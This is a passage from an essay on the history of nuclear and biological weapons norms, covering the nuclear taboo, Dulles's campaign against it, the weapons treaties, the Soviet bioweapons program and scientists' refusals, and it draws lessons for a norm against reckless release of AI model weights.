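The Soviet Union had good reasons to support the petition. Its conventional army was larger than the West's, while the United States relied heavily on nuclear weapons to defend its allies, so a stigma on the bomb would constrain Washington more than Moscow. Soviet diplomats regularly proposed banning nuclear use while their own country built bombs. China's leaders also promoted the petition, hoping it would make the United States less willing to use nuclear weapons in Korea. Most Western governments replied that they would not accept a ban on use without verified disarmament.

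American leaders thought the Soviet campaign was working. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records a meeting that February, during the Korean War. An American general believed that enemy troops were massing around Kaesong, in an area of about 28 square miles that the two sides had exempted from attack for truce talks. President Eisenhower suggested considering tactical atomic weapons, smaller ones meant for the battlefield, because the area was a good target for them. General Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unwise to mention this to the allies yet. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles then spoke of Soviet success in "setting atomic weapons apart" from all others and said the United States should try to break down "this false distinction".

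Dulles gave Moscow too much credit. Tannenwald argues that Soviet propaganda was effective partly because Western activists, developing countries and UN bodies were making similar demands for their own reasons. Without them, Washington could have dismissed the demands as a communist trick. It responded at first by defending the bomb more vigorously. But both superpowers felt they had to attend disarmament talks to look respectable, and even cynical participation kept the subject in the news.

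An insincere early sponsor does not necessarily ruin a stigma. In AI, companies that sell hosted access would profit from a campaign that discredited open weights, and their competitors would point this out. The Stockholm petition suggests that such a campaign can survive the suspicion if people with nothing to sell make the same argument.

### Fallout

The American public worried little about the bomb until the 1950s. In October 1949, people in Hiroshima broke American occupation rules to hold the first rally openly demanding the bomb's abolition, but a large movement began only after the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1954. Nuclear tests scattered fallout, radioactive debris that the wind carries over great distances. By July 1953, researchers had found strontium-90, which can cause cancer and genetic defects, in animal bones and milk products.

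Scientists and peace groups explained the danger to the public. In April 1957, Albert Schweitzer, a physician famous for his humanitarian work, warned in his "Declaration of Conscience" that more radioactivity from atomic bombs would be "a catastrophe for the human race". That November, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy ran an advertisement in the New York Times asking readers to put loyalty to humanity above their nation's interests. In Britain, Canon John Collins of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament told a meeting of 5,000 people that nuclear arms were perhaps the supreme moral issue of the day. Some protesters trespassed on weapons sites or sailed into testing zones, and newspapers covered the voyages widely.

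In Tannenwald's account, one of the movement's main achievements was to change how people saw the bomb. They had thought of it as a very large explosive, and came to see it as something more insidious, like a chemical or biological weapon, which was the comparison Groves had tried to prevent. The movement also made the bomb part of ordinary life, because a family in a country at peace could worry about contaminated milk. This fits Keck and Sikkink's point about bodily harm to innocent people. Campaigners against reckless AI release would find it much harder to point to a harm that is already reaching everyone.

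The campaign also gave people a way to argue with governments about a subject full of military secrets. Western governments responded by monitoring peace groups, trying to derail meetings of the international scientists' group Pugwash, and suppressing information about radiation. They also put out propaganda, some of which they knew was false.

In the mid-1950s, American polls began to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first, well before most leaders considered such a policy. Protests alone can't explain this, since they peaked later, in the late 1950s and early 1960s. By the mid-1950s the Soviet Union also had hydrogen bombs, and many Americans may have realized that a nuclear war would now reach them.

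### The campaign to make the bomb ordinary

The best test of the taboo's strength is the Eisenhower administration's attempt to get rid of it. The administration had the weapons, the money and the attention of the press. If it failed to make nuclear weapons acceptable, the stigma can't have merely reflected American power.

Part of the motive was financial. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 165th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) shows Eisenhower's advisers arguing in October about how much defense the economy could bear. The president said a plan left by the previous administration would have cost about $20 billion more. Tactical nuclear weapons looked cheaper than large armies. Eisenhower had reasoned similarly about Korea, where, according to another State Department record, he thought atomic weapons might cost less than conventional ones against enemy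 dugouts.

At the October meeting, Dulles complained that "we must manage to remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". He had been saying so since at least the spring, when S. Everett Gleason, who drafted the council's minutes, recorded that Eisenhower and Dulles completely agreed that the "tabu" would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted then that world opinion ruled out using an atomic bomb, and he wanted to start changing that opinion at once.

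The administration began with military planning, adopting a policy later in October 1953 of treating nuclear weapons in a war "as available for use as other munitions". Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, reported that the State and Defense Departments disagreed about what this wording meant. The armed services nevertheless built nuclear weapons into their doctrine. In December 1954, NATO endorsed the first use of tactical nuclear weapons against a Soviet conventional attack, and the United States moved large numbers of them to Europe. MacDonald notes that Eisenhower also authorized commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him.

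Persuading others was harder. At the Bermuda Conference of December 1953, the Americans made suggestions to Britain and France about "normalizing the use of atomic weapons", in the words of the State Department minutes. Dulles wrote in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* that Winston Churchill and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, saw a danger that the United States would act in a way "morally repellant to most of the world". They wanted Washington to wait after a local attack until public opinion had developed, which they expected to happen quickly, but they did not reject nuclear use outright.

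Dulles also argued his case in public. In December 1954 he told reporters that atomic weapons were merely more destructive than earlier weapons, and cited the bombing of German cities to show what conventional weapons could do. The United States issued its first formal defense of the legality of nuclear use in 1955. In March of that year, when a war with China over Formosa (Taiwan) seemed possible, Dulles called for urgent steps to create "a better public climate" for using atomic weapons, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 240th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). By 1957 he was writing in *Foreign Affairs* that new designs could confine the damage to chosen targets. He was, in effect, trying to take tactical weapons out of the category the UN had defined in 1948.

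In May 1957, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars and that a country using them would look like "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". He added that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, thought such weapons were wrong on religious grounds. The next year, President Eisenhower estimated that up to two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed his policy of threatening massive nuclear retaliation. When advisers enthusiastically reported on weapons tests in August 1958, he answered that the new bombs were not as powerful as world opinion.

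The policy failed for several reasons. Hydrogen bombs had made nuclear war sound like the end of the world, and small warheads shared that reputation. Fallout made it hard to believe that a nuclear weapon could be clean. The policy's aims also conflicted, since the United States wanted its enemies to dread its nuclear weapons and everyone else to find them unremarkable. The military half of the program went much better than the moral half. When Eisenhower left office in 1961, officials were still arguing about whether to treat nuclear weapons as conventional ones in their planning.

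Because the minutes were secret, they are better evidence than the public denials of governments accused of using gas. Dulles had no reason to invent a taboo that he and the colleagues he was speaking to disliked. But the minutes mainly show that he and Eisenhower worried about other people's disgust, which they did not share. According to the State Department, the council had agreed to use atomic bombs if the communists broke the Korean armistice. The stigma made a nuclear strike politically harder, but not unthinkable.

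### How nonuse became an obligation

Every crisis that ended without a nuclear strike made a later one harder to justify. The Joint Chiefs noticed this after Korea and worried about the precedent. American leaders then did not use the bomb during the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam or the confrontations over Taiwan. Their reasons varied, and some had nothing to do with morality, but anyone who later wanted to use the bomb had to explain why the new case was different from all the earlier ones.

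By the 1960s, some senior American officials had moral objections of their own. Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that a nuclear attack would have left Americans wearing "the mark of Cain for generations to come". He and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made it known that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first, although NATO's strategy still depended on threatening to do so. They also had electronic locks fitted to warheads to prevent unauthorized launches. In 1972, President Nixon talked to Henry Kissinger about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam. Tannenwald regards this as bluff, since both men knew that other people's beliefs constrained them even if they did not share them.

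The political scientist Scott Sagan prefers to call the nonuse of nuclear weapons a tradition, because he thinks prudence and worries about precedent explain it better than a taboo does. The difference would matter most after a violation. A tradition that rests on each side's restraint tends to end when one side breaks it, whereas people can still believe an act is wrong after someone commits it. Tannenwald thinks the nuclear taboo might survive a single use, especially by terrorists or an isolated state, if other governments responded with outrage and did not retaliate in kind. She admits that it is more fragile than the taboo on incest, because a nuclear explosion is impossible to hide and there are few states to repair the damage to the taboo.

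By 1994, the share of Americans who approved of the 1945 atomic bombings had fallen from 86 percent to slightly more than half. This is a hint that more than prudence was involved, because they had no strategic reason to change their minds about a war that was long over. Tannenwald suggests that the stigma on nuclear weapons may explain the shift, though she adds that Americans had also become less racist toward the Japanese.

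### Treaties and the price of a clear line

Under pressure from the public, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, and in 1963 they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere. Governments had never before banned the testing of a weapon. The agreement addressed the campaigners' most vivid grievance but left the arsenals intact. The movement soon faded as activists turned their attention to the Vietnam War.

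From 1961, newly independent and nonaligned countries passed General Assembly resolutions that equated nuclear use with crimes against humanity. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both superpowers into more cooperation. According to Tannenwald, the United States first accepted a legal restriction on its right to use nuclear weapons in 1967, when it joined an agreement for a nuclear-free zone in Latin America that Mexico had first proposed. In 1978, the nuclear powers promised not to use their weapons against Non-Proliferation Treaty members that had none. This promise was not legally binding, but Eisenhower's government would have been unlikely to make it.

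Keeping a clear line against nuclear explosions meant giving up some uses that might have been beneficial. During the treaty negotiations of 1965–68, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked for an exemption for industrial explosions, but the government's arms control agency wanted the rules to cover every nuclear explosion. The government abandoned the industrial program in 1974, partly because of doubts about its feasibility and environmental effects. Thomas Schelling thought the decisive objection was that peaceful explosions would get the world used to nuclear explosions in general.

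Something similar happened a few years later with the neutron bomb, a small warhead that produced less blast and heat and more radiation. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann observed that in principle it met the traditional requirements for a just weapon. Opponents feared that it would make nuclear war seem more acceptable. After a public outcry, President Carter decided not to build it, though the United States kept the much more destructive warheads already in its arsenal.

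These sacrifices were small, because industrial nuclear explosions were of doubtful value and the United States had plenty of other warheads. A ban on publishing any model weights would require a much larger sacrifice.

### From use to possession

By the 1960s, most governments had accepted the view that nuclear weapons were for deterrence, not use. This view helped the taboo but also gave the nuclear powers a respectable reason to keep their weapons. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was an attempt to remove that reason.

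The campaign for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons resembled the one against fallout. Conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014 discussed what nuclear explosions do to people, and the Mexican meeting concluded that governments usually prohibit a weapon before they eliminate it. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of nongovernmental groups, pressed for a ban even if the nuclear powers stayed away. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. Members give up nuclear weapons and also take on duties to help victims and clean up contaminated land. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calls these duties a unique feature of the treaty in an Africanews report, *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026).

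At their meeting in March 2025, the members condemned deterrence itself, declaring that it depends on the existence of a nuclear risk that threatens everyone's survival. MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) describes this as the strongest condemnation of deterrence ever made in a multinational forum. Italy, a NATO member, did not even send an observer.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) reports, and neither has any NATO country. The German foreign minister said in 2017 that his country could not support the ban because it relied on nuclear deterrence against Russia. The treaty condemns an arrangement that such governments believe keeps them safe, and agreement among other countries has not changed their minds.

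The treaty's first Review Conference opened in New York on November 30, 2026. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons under apartheid and then destroyed them, presided. The treaty has 75 member states, and 26 more have signed but not ratified it, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). Delegates were supposed to produce a five-year action plan by December 4. In the first days, they broadly reaffirmed the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons and called for more members and a way to verify disarmament, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. The outcome was still undecided on December 3, when Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist, addressed the conference for International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW, 2026).

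Even a strong final document would come only from states without nuclear weapons. The treaty had 73 members in March 2025 and gained two in about the next 20 months. There is no sign of a cascade, probably because the critical states refuse to join. Owners of a dangerous thing would more easily accept a rule against using it or giving it away than a rule against having it. This is another reason to aim a norm for AI at reckless release rather than possession.

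### Threats since 2017

In 2005, Tannenwald listed several ways the taboo could unravel. More states might acquire nuclear weapons, the existing nuclear powers might find new roles for them or rely on nuclear threats, and small warheads might blur the line between nuclear and conventional war. Some of this has happened. President Trump threatened North Korea in 2017. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, President Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face "consequences they have never seen". MacDonald judges that both countries have also put more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons. Russia had already abandoned the Soviet pledge of no first use in 1993.

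The threats' effect on the norm is less clear. MacDonald worries that they make nuclear use seem like a real option even when no state's existence is at stake. But a nuclear threat is frightening largely because people find the weapon horrifying, so Putin was also exploiting the stigma. The effect also depends heavily on how others respond. In 2022, the United States did not raise its nuclear alert level, and it postponed a missile test that Russia might have found provocative. MacDonald cautiously takes this as evidence that the taboo is durable, but ordinary fear of escalation would explain it just as well. If other leaders conclude that Putin's threats kept Western troops out of Ukraine, they may be tempted to make similar threats.

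The agreements around the taboo are in worse shape. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, which left those arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972, according to the president of the UN General Assembly. In March, President Macron announced that France would add to its arsenal of 290 warheads. Trump has said that he intends to resume nuclear testing because "other countries are doing it too" (The Straits Times, *Crunch nuclear proliferation meeting at UN amid raging global wars*). In April, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the number of warheads was rising for the first time in decades (The Astana Times, *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York*, 2026). The treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 both failed to agree on a final document.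 Hossain reported in June 2026, a few weeks after the next conference, that progress had stalled (*Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife*).

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war during this period, so the central prohibition has held. But Tannenwald saw the surrounding agreements as an important support for it, because each created another forum where a leader would have to defend a nuclear strike. As governments let the agreements lapse, the taboo depends more on what a few leaders believe.

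## Renunciation and secret violation: biological weapons

A nuclear weapon requires uranium or plutonium of a kind that is rare and hard to produce, whereas biological weapons start from germs that mostly exist in nature. Universities teach students to grow such organisms, and vaccine makers grow them every day. Of all the weapons governments have banned, biological weapons have the most in common with AI models, because the knowledge behind them is inexpensive to acquire, widely taught and mostly used for good.

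Armies have hardly ever used biological weapons. Meselson (2001), in *The Problem of Biological Weapons*, counts only one apparent case since the technology became available, the Japanese army's attacks in Manchuria. He observes that people have often admired weapons that cut or blast but have generally reviled disease and poison. This disgust did not stop governments from preparing for germ warfare. By the end of the Second World War, the American center at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had some 250 buildings and 3,400 employees. In the 1950s, the United States secretly released noninfectious aerosols in Minneapolis, St. Louis and Winnipeg to help plan anthrax attacks on Soviet cities. It later stockpiled several diseases for use against people and crops.

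### The argument against a cheap weapon

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist known for showing how DNA copies itself, came across the US biological weapons program by accident. In the summer of 1963, the new US arms control agency, where he was a consultant, wanted him to study nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about the subject and asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls asking a colonel at Fort Detrick why the United States made anthrax. The colonel answered that it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

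Meselson thought the best reason for the United States to stop developing biological weapons was that other states could copy them. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most of its enemies could not, so it had no interest in introducing "a super cheap strategic weapon" that anybody could have. American tests had shown that biological weapons could kill over large areas, though with a lot of uncertainty. Developing them further would add little to the power of a country that already had hydrogen bombs. But other states could copy the technology much more easily than invent it, and a weak state that did so would gain a power to destroy that only a few governments possessed. Meselson therefore thought the United States should give up the weapons publicly and help keep everyone else from getting them.

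People can accept this argument without thinking germ warfare is wrong. A general who found it acceptable could still agree that his own country would be worse off if it spread.

Meselson repeated his case to almost anyone in Washington who would listen. He also opposed permitting only biological weapons that make people ill without killing them. He told The Harvard Crimson (*Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers*, 1966) that commanders would use such weapons together with lethal ones. Foreign governments would also be unable to check that a country's weapons were nonlethal, because biology had nothing like the seismographs that detect nuclear tests. His reasoning resembles Schelling's case for "no gas" over "some gas".

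Meselson also knew Henry Kissinger. They used to eat lunch in the same Harvard building, and after Richard Nixon chose Kissinger as his national security adviser, the two ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson also gave him a copy of Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain*, about a deadly organism from space, which Kissinger passed on to the president. In April 1969, Meselson briefed senators in a closed session, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969).

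This is largely Meselson's own account, given more than fifty years later, and it probably makes his part look larger than it was. Document summaries in the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate review of the weapons programs, and that the American ambassador to the United Nations warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in difficulty if the government had no settled position. Meselson gave a good argument to officials who were already looking for a policy.

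### What Nixon gave up, and why

On November 25, 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defense. He said that such weapons could have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". The promise was unconditional and did not depend on what the Soviet Union did. He also supported a British draft treaty and asked the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol, which the United States had not ratified in more than forty years.

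The military had its own reasons to doubt biological weapons. The government's six-month review found that they offered no compelling military advantage. Their effects depended on the weather, and infected soldiers can fight for days before falling ill. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still disliked giving up any weapon, and Meselson jokingly suggests that they would have objected to any ban because of the precedent.

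Nixon treated chemical weapons differently. He renounced only the first use of lethal gas and kept the stockpile for retaliation. The difference makes more sense as a military calculation than as revulsion against poison, which should have counted against nerve gas as well. American commanders wanted to be able to answer a Soviet gas attack in kind. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) told officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer separately to a chemical warfare program and a biological research program, which made it easier to condemn biological weapons while keeping chemical ones.

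The announcement was probably partly calculated, too. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a book on the American program, suggests that Nixon wanted other countries to believe biological weapons were not worth the effort, although secret American trials had shown how many people they could kill. It adds that the government was under intense criticism for spraying herbicides in Vietnam. Giving up biological weapons was an easy way to look humane, because the armed forces hardly wanted them.

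Moral opinion mattered more in the dispute over toxins, poisons that living things produce. Nixon's statement had not mentioned them. Chemists can make some toxins in a laboratory, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to classify them as chemical weapons so that the army could keep them. Kissinger favored a compromise that would ban toxins from living organisms but allow the same substances if chemists had made them, although nobody on a battlefield could easily have told the two apart.

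In January 1970, Meselson urged Kissinger in *What Policy for Toxins?* (Meselson, 1970) to group toxins with biological weapons and so help rule out "the use of disease as a weapon of war". He quoted a question from a Washington Post editorial about how the president could renounce nerve gas "only to accept botulism". The question was not quite fair, since Nixon had renounced only the first use of nerve gas. But according to Meselson, Kissinger later told him that the passage on the president's credibility was the only part that mattered to Nixon and, more coarsely, that nobody cared about toxins anyway. Nixon renounced all toxins in February.

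Self-interest seems to have been the main reason for the 1969 renunciation, and the fear of looking bad settled a smaller question a few months later. Meselson had a moral aim, but he succeeded partly because he gave powerful people a selfish reason to share it. His argument appeals most to whoever is ahead. A government whose companies lead in AI might oppose the spread of dangerous capabilities for much the same reason, but a developer trying to catch up by giving its models away would find the argument far less persuasive.

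### Banning a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its first article forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs and toxins unless the type and amount are justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, so a laboratory may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine. Protective work includes masks and detectors. The article also forbids weapons and delivery equipment designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes, such as a bomb filled with anthrax bacteria.

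A simple list of banned materials would not have worked. Anthrax is a natural disease of cattle, so vets and doctors have to be able to study it. Doctors now use botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, as a medicine. Factories are also hard to classify. In 1944 the United States built a plant in Indiana to produce anthrax bombs, and after the war the government leased it to a company that made antibiotics. Meselson explains that the purpose test was meant to allow legitimate work and to keep the treaty from going out of date, since a list would miss any germ discovered or designed later.

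*BWC Article X* (2025) describes Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention as a duty to cooperate and to ensure the "broadest accessibility" of biology for peaceful purposes. Members of the convention therefore have to spread the science while preventing its use in weapons.

A purpose test is hard to apply because purposes are hard to see. A sample looks the same whatever its owner intends. Quantity gives some evidence, because developing a vaccine doesn't require a ton of anthrax, but a small laboratory could be working on either vaccines or weapons. Defensive research makes the distinction harder still, since designing protection against a disease requires studying how an enemy might spread it. In the autumn of 1969, officials reviewing American policy had already asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research, according to minutes published by the Nixon Library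 (2019).

A purpose test would be of little use against reckless AI release, since most developers who publish a model have peaceful purposes.

The negotiators of 1972 also left out any means of checking compliance. The convention had no inspectors, organization, budget or penalties of its own. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

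### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and became one of the three governments that keep its official documents, along with the United States and Britain. It then expanded its biological weapons program. From about 1973, much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization whose institutes also did real medical research. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people, including many scientists who could have refused to take part.

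In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union built a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that could have started making anthrax bombs at short notice. Its former deputy director said it carried out test runs but never produced a stockpile. On an island in the Aral Sea, the military tested missiles and aircraft for spreading disease. In 1998 a Moscow newspaper quoted the general in charge of Russia's biological defense as saying that this work had been "in direct violation of the anti-biological treaty".

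Former officials of the Soviet program have said they believed Nixon's renunciation was a hoax to hide a secret American program. This may be an excuse, since people who broke a treaty have good reason to claim they thought the other side was breaking it too. But the suspicion was not absurd, because the United States had run a large program until 1969 and led the world in molecular biology, and Soviet officials could not visit its laboratories to see what had changed. Meselson's argument required a convincing renunciation, and the American one apparently did not convince the Soviet Union, the country it most needed to convince.

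Inspections might have settled unfounded suspicions as well as exposed real violations, and Meselson lists both among their benefits. Inspectors alone probably would not have stopped the Soviet program, but they would have given the United States a way to show that it was keeping its word.

### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. When the United States suggested that the anthrax had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, the Soviet government denied it. Soviet doctors were still presenting the meat explanation to American audiences in 1988. Even Matthew Meselson, a leading expert on biological weapons, found it plausible at the time, which shows how hard it was to identify the cause from a distance.

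In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that military work had caused it. Meselson took a team to the city that year and later discussed the investigation in Digital Watch's *Fireside chat with Dr Matthew Meselson*. Two local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples and notes. The team interviewed families to find out where the victims had been in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from the military site in the direction the wind had blown on April 2. Livestock had died farther along the same line. If bad meat had caused the outbreak, the location of the cases would have matched where the meat was distributed.

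The Soviet government hid the cause of dozens of deaths in a large city for thirteen years. Laboratories where nobody had died were much easier to hide. Syria's gas attacks left victims and samples for inspectors to examine, but developing a biological weapon may leave no evidence visible to outsiders unless something goes wrong.

The Soviet government never claimed a right to biological weapons and respected the norm in public while secretly building one of the largest programs in history. The stigma affected where people did the work and what they called it. Secrecy also made the weapons less useful, since a government can't openly threaten an enemy with a weapon it denies having. It probably harmed the people of Sverdlovsk too, whose doctors had to treat an unusual epidemic while officials misled them about its source.

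A developer can't publish a model's weights in secret, but it can easily hide what it knew about the model's dangers beforehand. If the public stigmatizes only companies whose tests reveal a danger, other companies will have a reason to hide their results or avoid testing. This is another reason to treat untested releases as reckless, though doing so helps only if outsiders can check the tests.

### People whom disgrace does not reach

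Some people don't care what the rest of the world thinks of them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was near, tried several times in the early 1990s to spread disease and toxins. As far as anyone knows, these attempts injured nobody. The sect then turned to sarin, which it used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995, its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

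The stigma on such weapons did not restrain Aum's leaders. If anything, the horror the weapons provoked was part of their appeal. The leaders expected to survive the apocalypse and regarded outsiders as already lost, so they did not fear condemnation.

Aum was limited mainly by its own incompetence. It had plenty of money and some trained scientists, but they lacked practical experience with biological weapons. A secretive group built on obedience is also bad at finding its own mistakes. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who discusses his book on biological weapons at Rorotoko, also studies the obstacles that Aum and Al-Qaeda faced. Even the American government needed thousands of people and many years to develop biological weapons. Meselson cites the size of Fort Detrick as evidence that such weapons are harder to make than people often assume.

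The norm may still have protected people from Aum indirectly. When governments don't develop a weapon, or at least have to hide the work, fewer people learn how to make it and nobody can openly sell it. An AI model that could replace the missing expertise would weaken this protection. A norm against reckless release would therefore have to influence the companies that supply the models. A software company cares what its customers, employees and investors think, even if some people who download its models have nothing to lose from public disapproval.

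In 2001, Meselson argued that the future of biological weapons would depend less on cults and lone misanthropes than on the policies of the major powers. That autumn, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist in the army's defensive program at Fort Detrick. He killed himself before he could be tried, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had access to anthrax through protective work that the convention allows.

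### Negotiations without inspectors

During the 1990s, the convention's members tried to negotiate a protocol on verification. They broadly agreed that the protocol should create an international organization, require governments to declare certain laboratories and let members request investigations. But some governments and pharmaceutical trade associations opposed random visits to declared sites. The negotiations collapsed after the United States withdrew in 2001.

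The chemical industry had been much more helpful. Meselson told Statecraft that after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* turned the public against chemicals, companies liked being seen to oppose chemical weapons. Monsanto and DuPont lent staff to help design inspections that would not reveal their trade secrets. He believes the drug industry's association never consulted its members. After the talks had failed, Roy Vagelos, who had run the drug company Merck, told him, "We would welcome verification!" One executive's opinion doesn't prove the industry would have agreed, but it is a good reason not to assume that a trade association speaks for every company.

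In 2022, a review conference created a working group to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). The group can decide only by consensus. It failed to adopt its final report in December 2025 and had to continue into 2026 (Guthrie, 2025). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the countries that had raised objections in recent sessions.

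By the end of the August session, the delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close they are to success, because the agreement on each part lapses if the members don't accept the whole. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last five working days are scheduled for December 7–11, 2026, before the next review conference in 2027.

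The draft would create one body to review scientific developments and another to promote peaceful cooperation. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argued in November that any new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks. In August, negotiators were still discussing which verification topics future talks should cover, so even a deal in December would not send inspectors to any laboratory.

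Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, nevertheless thinks the convention deserves more credit than it gets, because it played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. The record is better than the Soviet case alone would suggest, but American officials doubted in 1969 that the weapons were useful, and such doubts could explain much of it.

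## When scientists refuse, and when they do not

The Soviet Union could not have built its secret biological weapons program without thousands of trained scientists. Any government that wants an advanced weapon needs such people. This gives them power over the weapon that other citizens lack, and professional refusal is an attempt to use that power.

Refusal can work in four ways. Scientists may withhold a skill so scarce that the work slows or stops without them. They may warn the public about a danger that only insiders understand. Respected scientists who stay away may lower the work's standing, so that it attracts less money and fewer talented recruits. A joint pledge can bind colleagues who would otherwise take the job, reasoning that somebody else will if they don't. One protest often combines several of these methods, but some methods have worked much better than others.

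### Withholding skill

Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch were the first to explain nuclear fission, the process behind the atomic bomb. She was of Jewish descent and had barely escaped the Nazis, so she had good reason to want Germany defeated. The mathematician Y Cooper writes in Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* that Meitner turned down an invitation to join the Manhattan Project, saying "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Hundreds of other leading scientists accepted, including Frisch, and there is no sign that her absence delayed the bomb.

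Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, because he thought the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using his own. According to a summary of an interview with him at Digital Commonwealth, he later realized that stopping Hitler might not have been the project's purpose. He was unhappy but stayed because, as he explains in *Joseph Rotblat*, the Germans might still have found a shortcut. He resigned when he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its project long before. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds.

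American officials had a thick file accusing Rotblat of spying, and, according to *Rotblat* (2009), they did not allow him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Because his colleagues didn't know his reasons, his refusal could not warn or persuade them. It only deprived the project of his labor, which it could easily spare. His colleagues kept working even after Germany surrendered. Rotblat later compared the work to an addiction, in which people carry on "for the sake of producing a gadget" and find a justification afterwards.

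Peter Hagelstein was probably harder to replace. He was the architect of the X-ray laser that helped inspire the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. The Scientist's *So They Say* reports that he resigned from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, sold his house, called in sick with the flu and went into hiding. Livermore continued the research without him. The laser never became a weapon, but it might have failed even if he had stayed, because the physics was so difficult.

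Few scientists have refused weapons work in wartime. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led Germany's gas program in the First World War, recruited several gifted colleagues to help release chlorine at the front. Von Hippel (2010) notes that the physicist James Franck was one of them. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial product, so a few refusals would hardly have kept it from the army. The work did not ruin Haber's reputation among scientists, and he received a Nobel Prize in 1919 for his earlier discovery of how to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air.

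### Warnings from the inside

Thirty years after serving under Haber, Franck chaired a committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago. In June 1945, the committee advised the government against a surprise atomic attack on Japan (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). The scientists wanted a say in how officials used the bomb, which was nearly finished, but they weren't refusing to work on it.

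Scientists in other countries already understood the basic physics, so Franck and his colleagues expected the United States to keep its lead for only a few years. After that, they argued, its safety would depend on an international agreement, and other governments would hardly trust it to negotiate one if it first used the bomb to destroy a Japanese city without warning. The committee instead proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the Allied nations in a desert or on a barren island.

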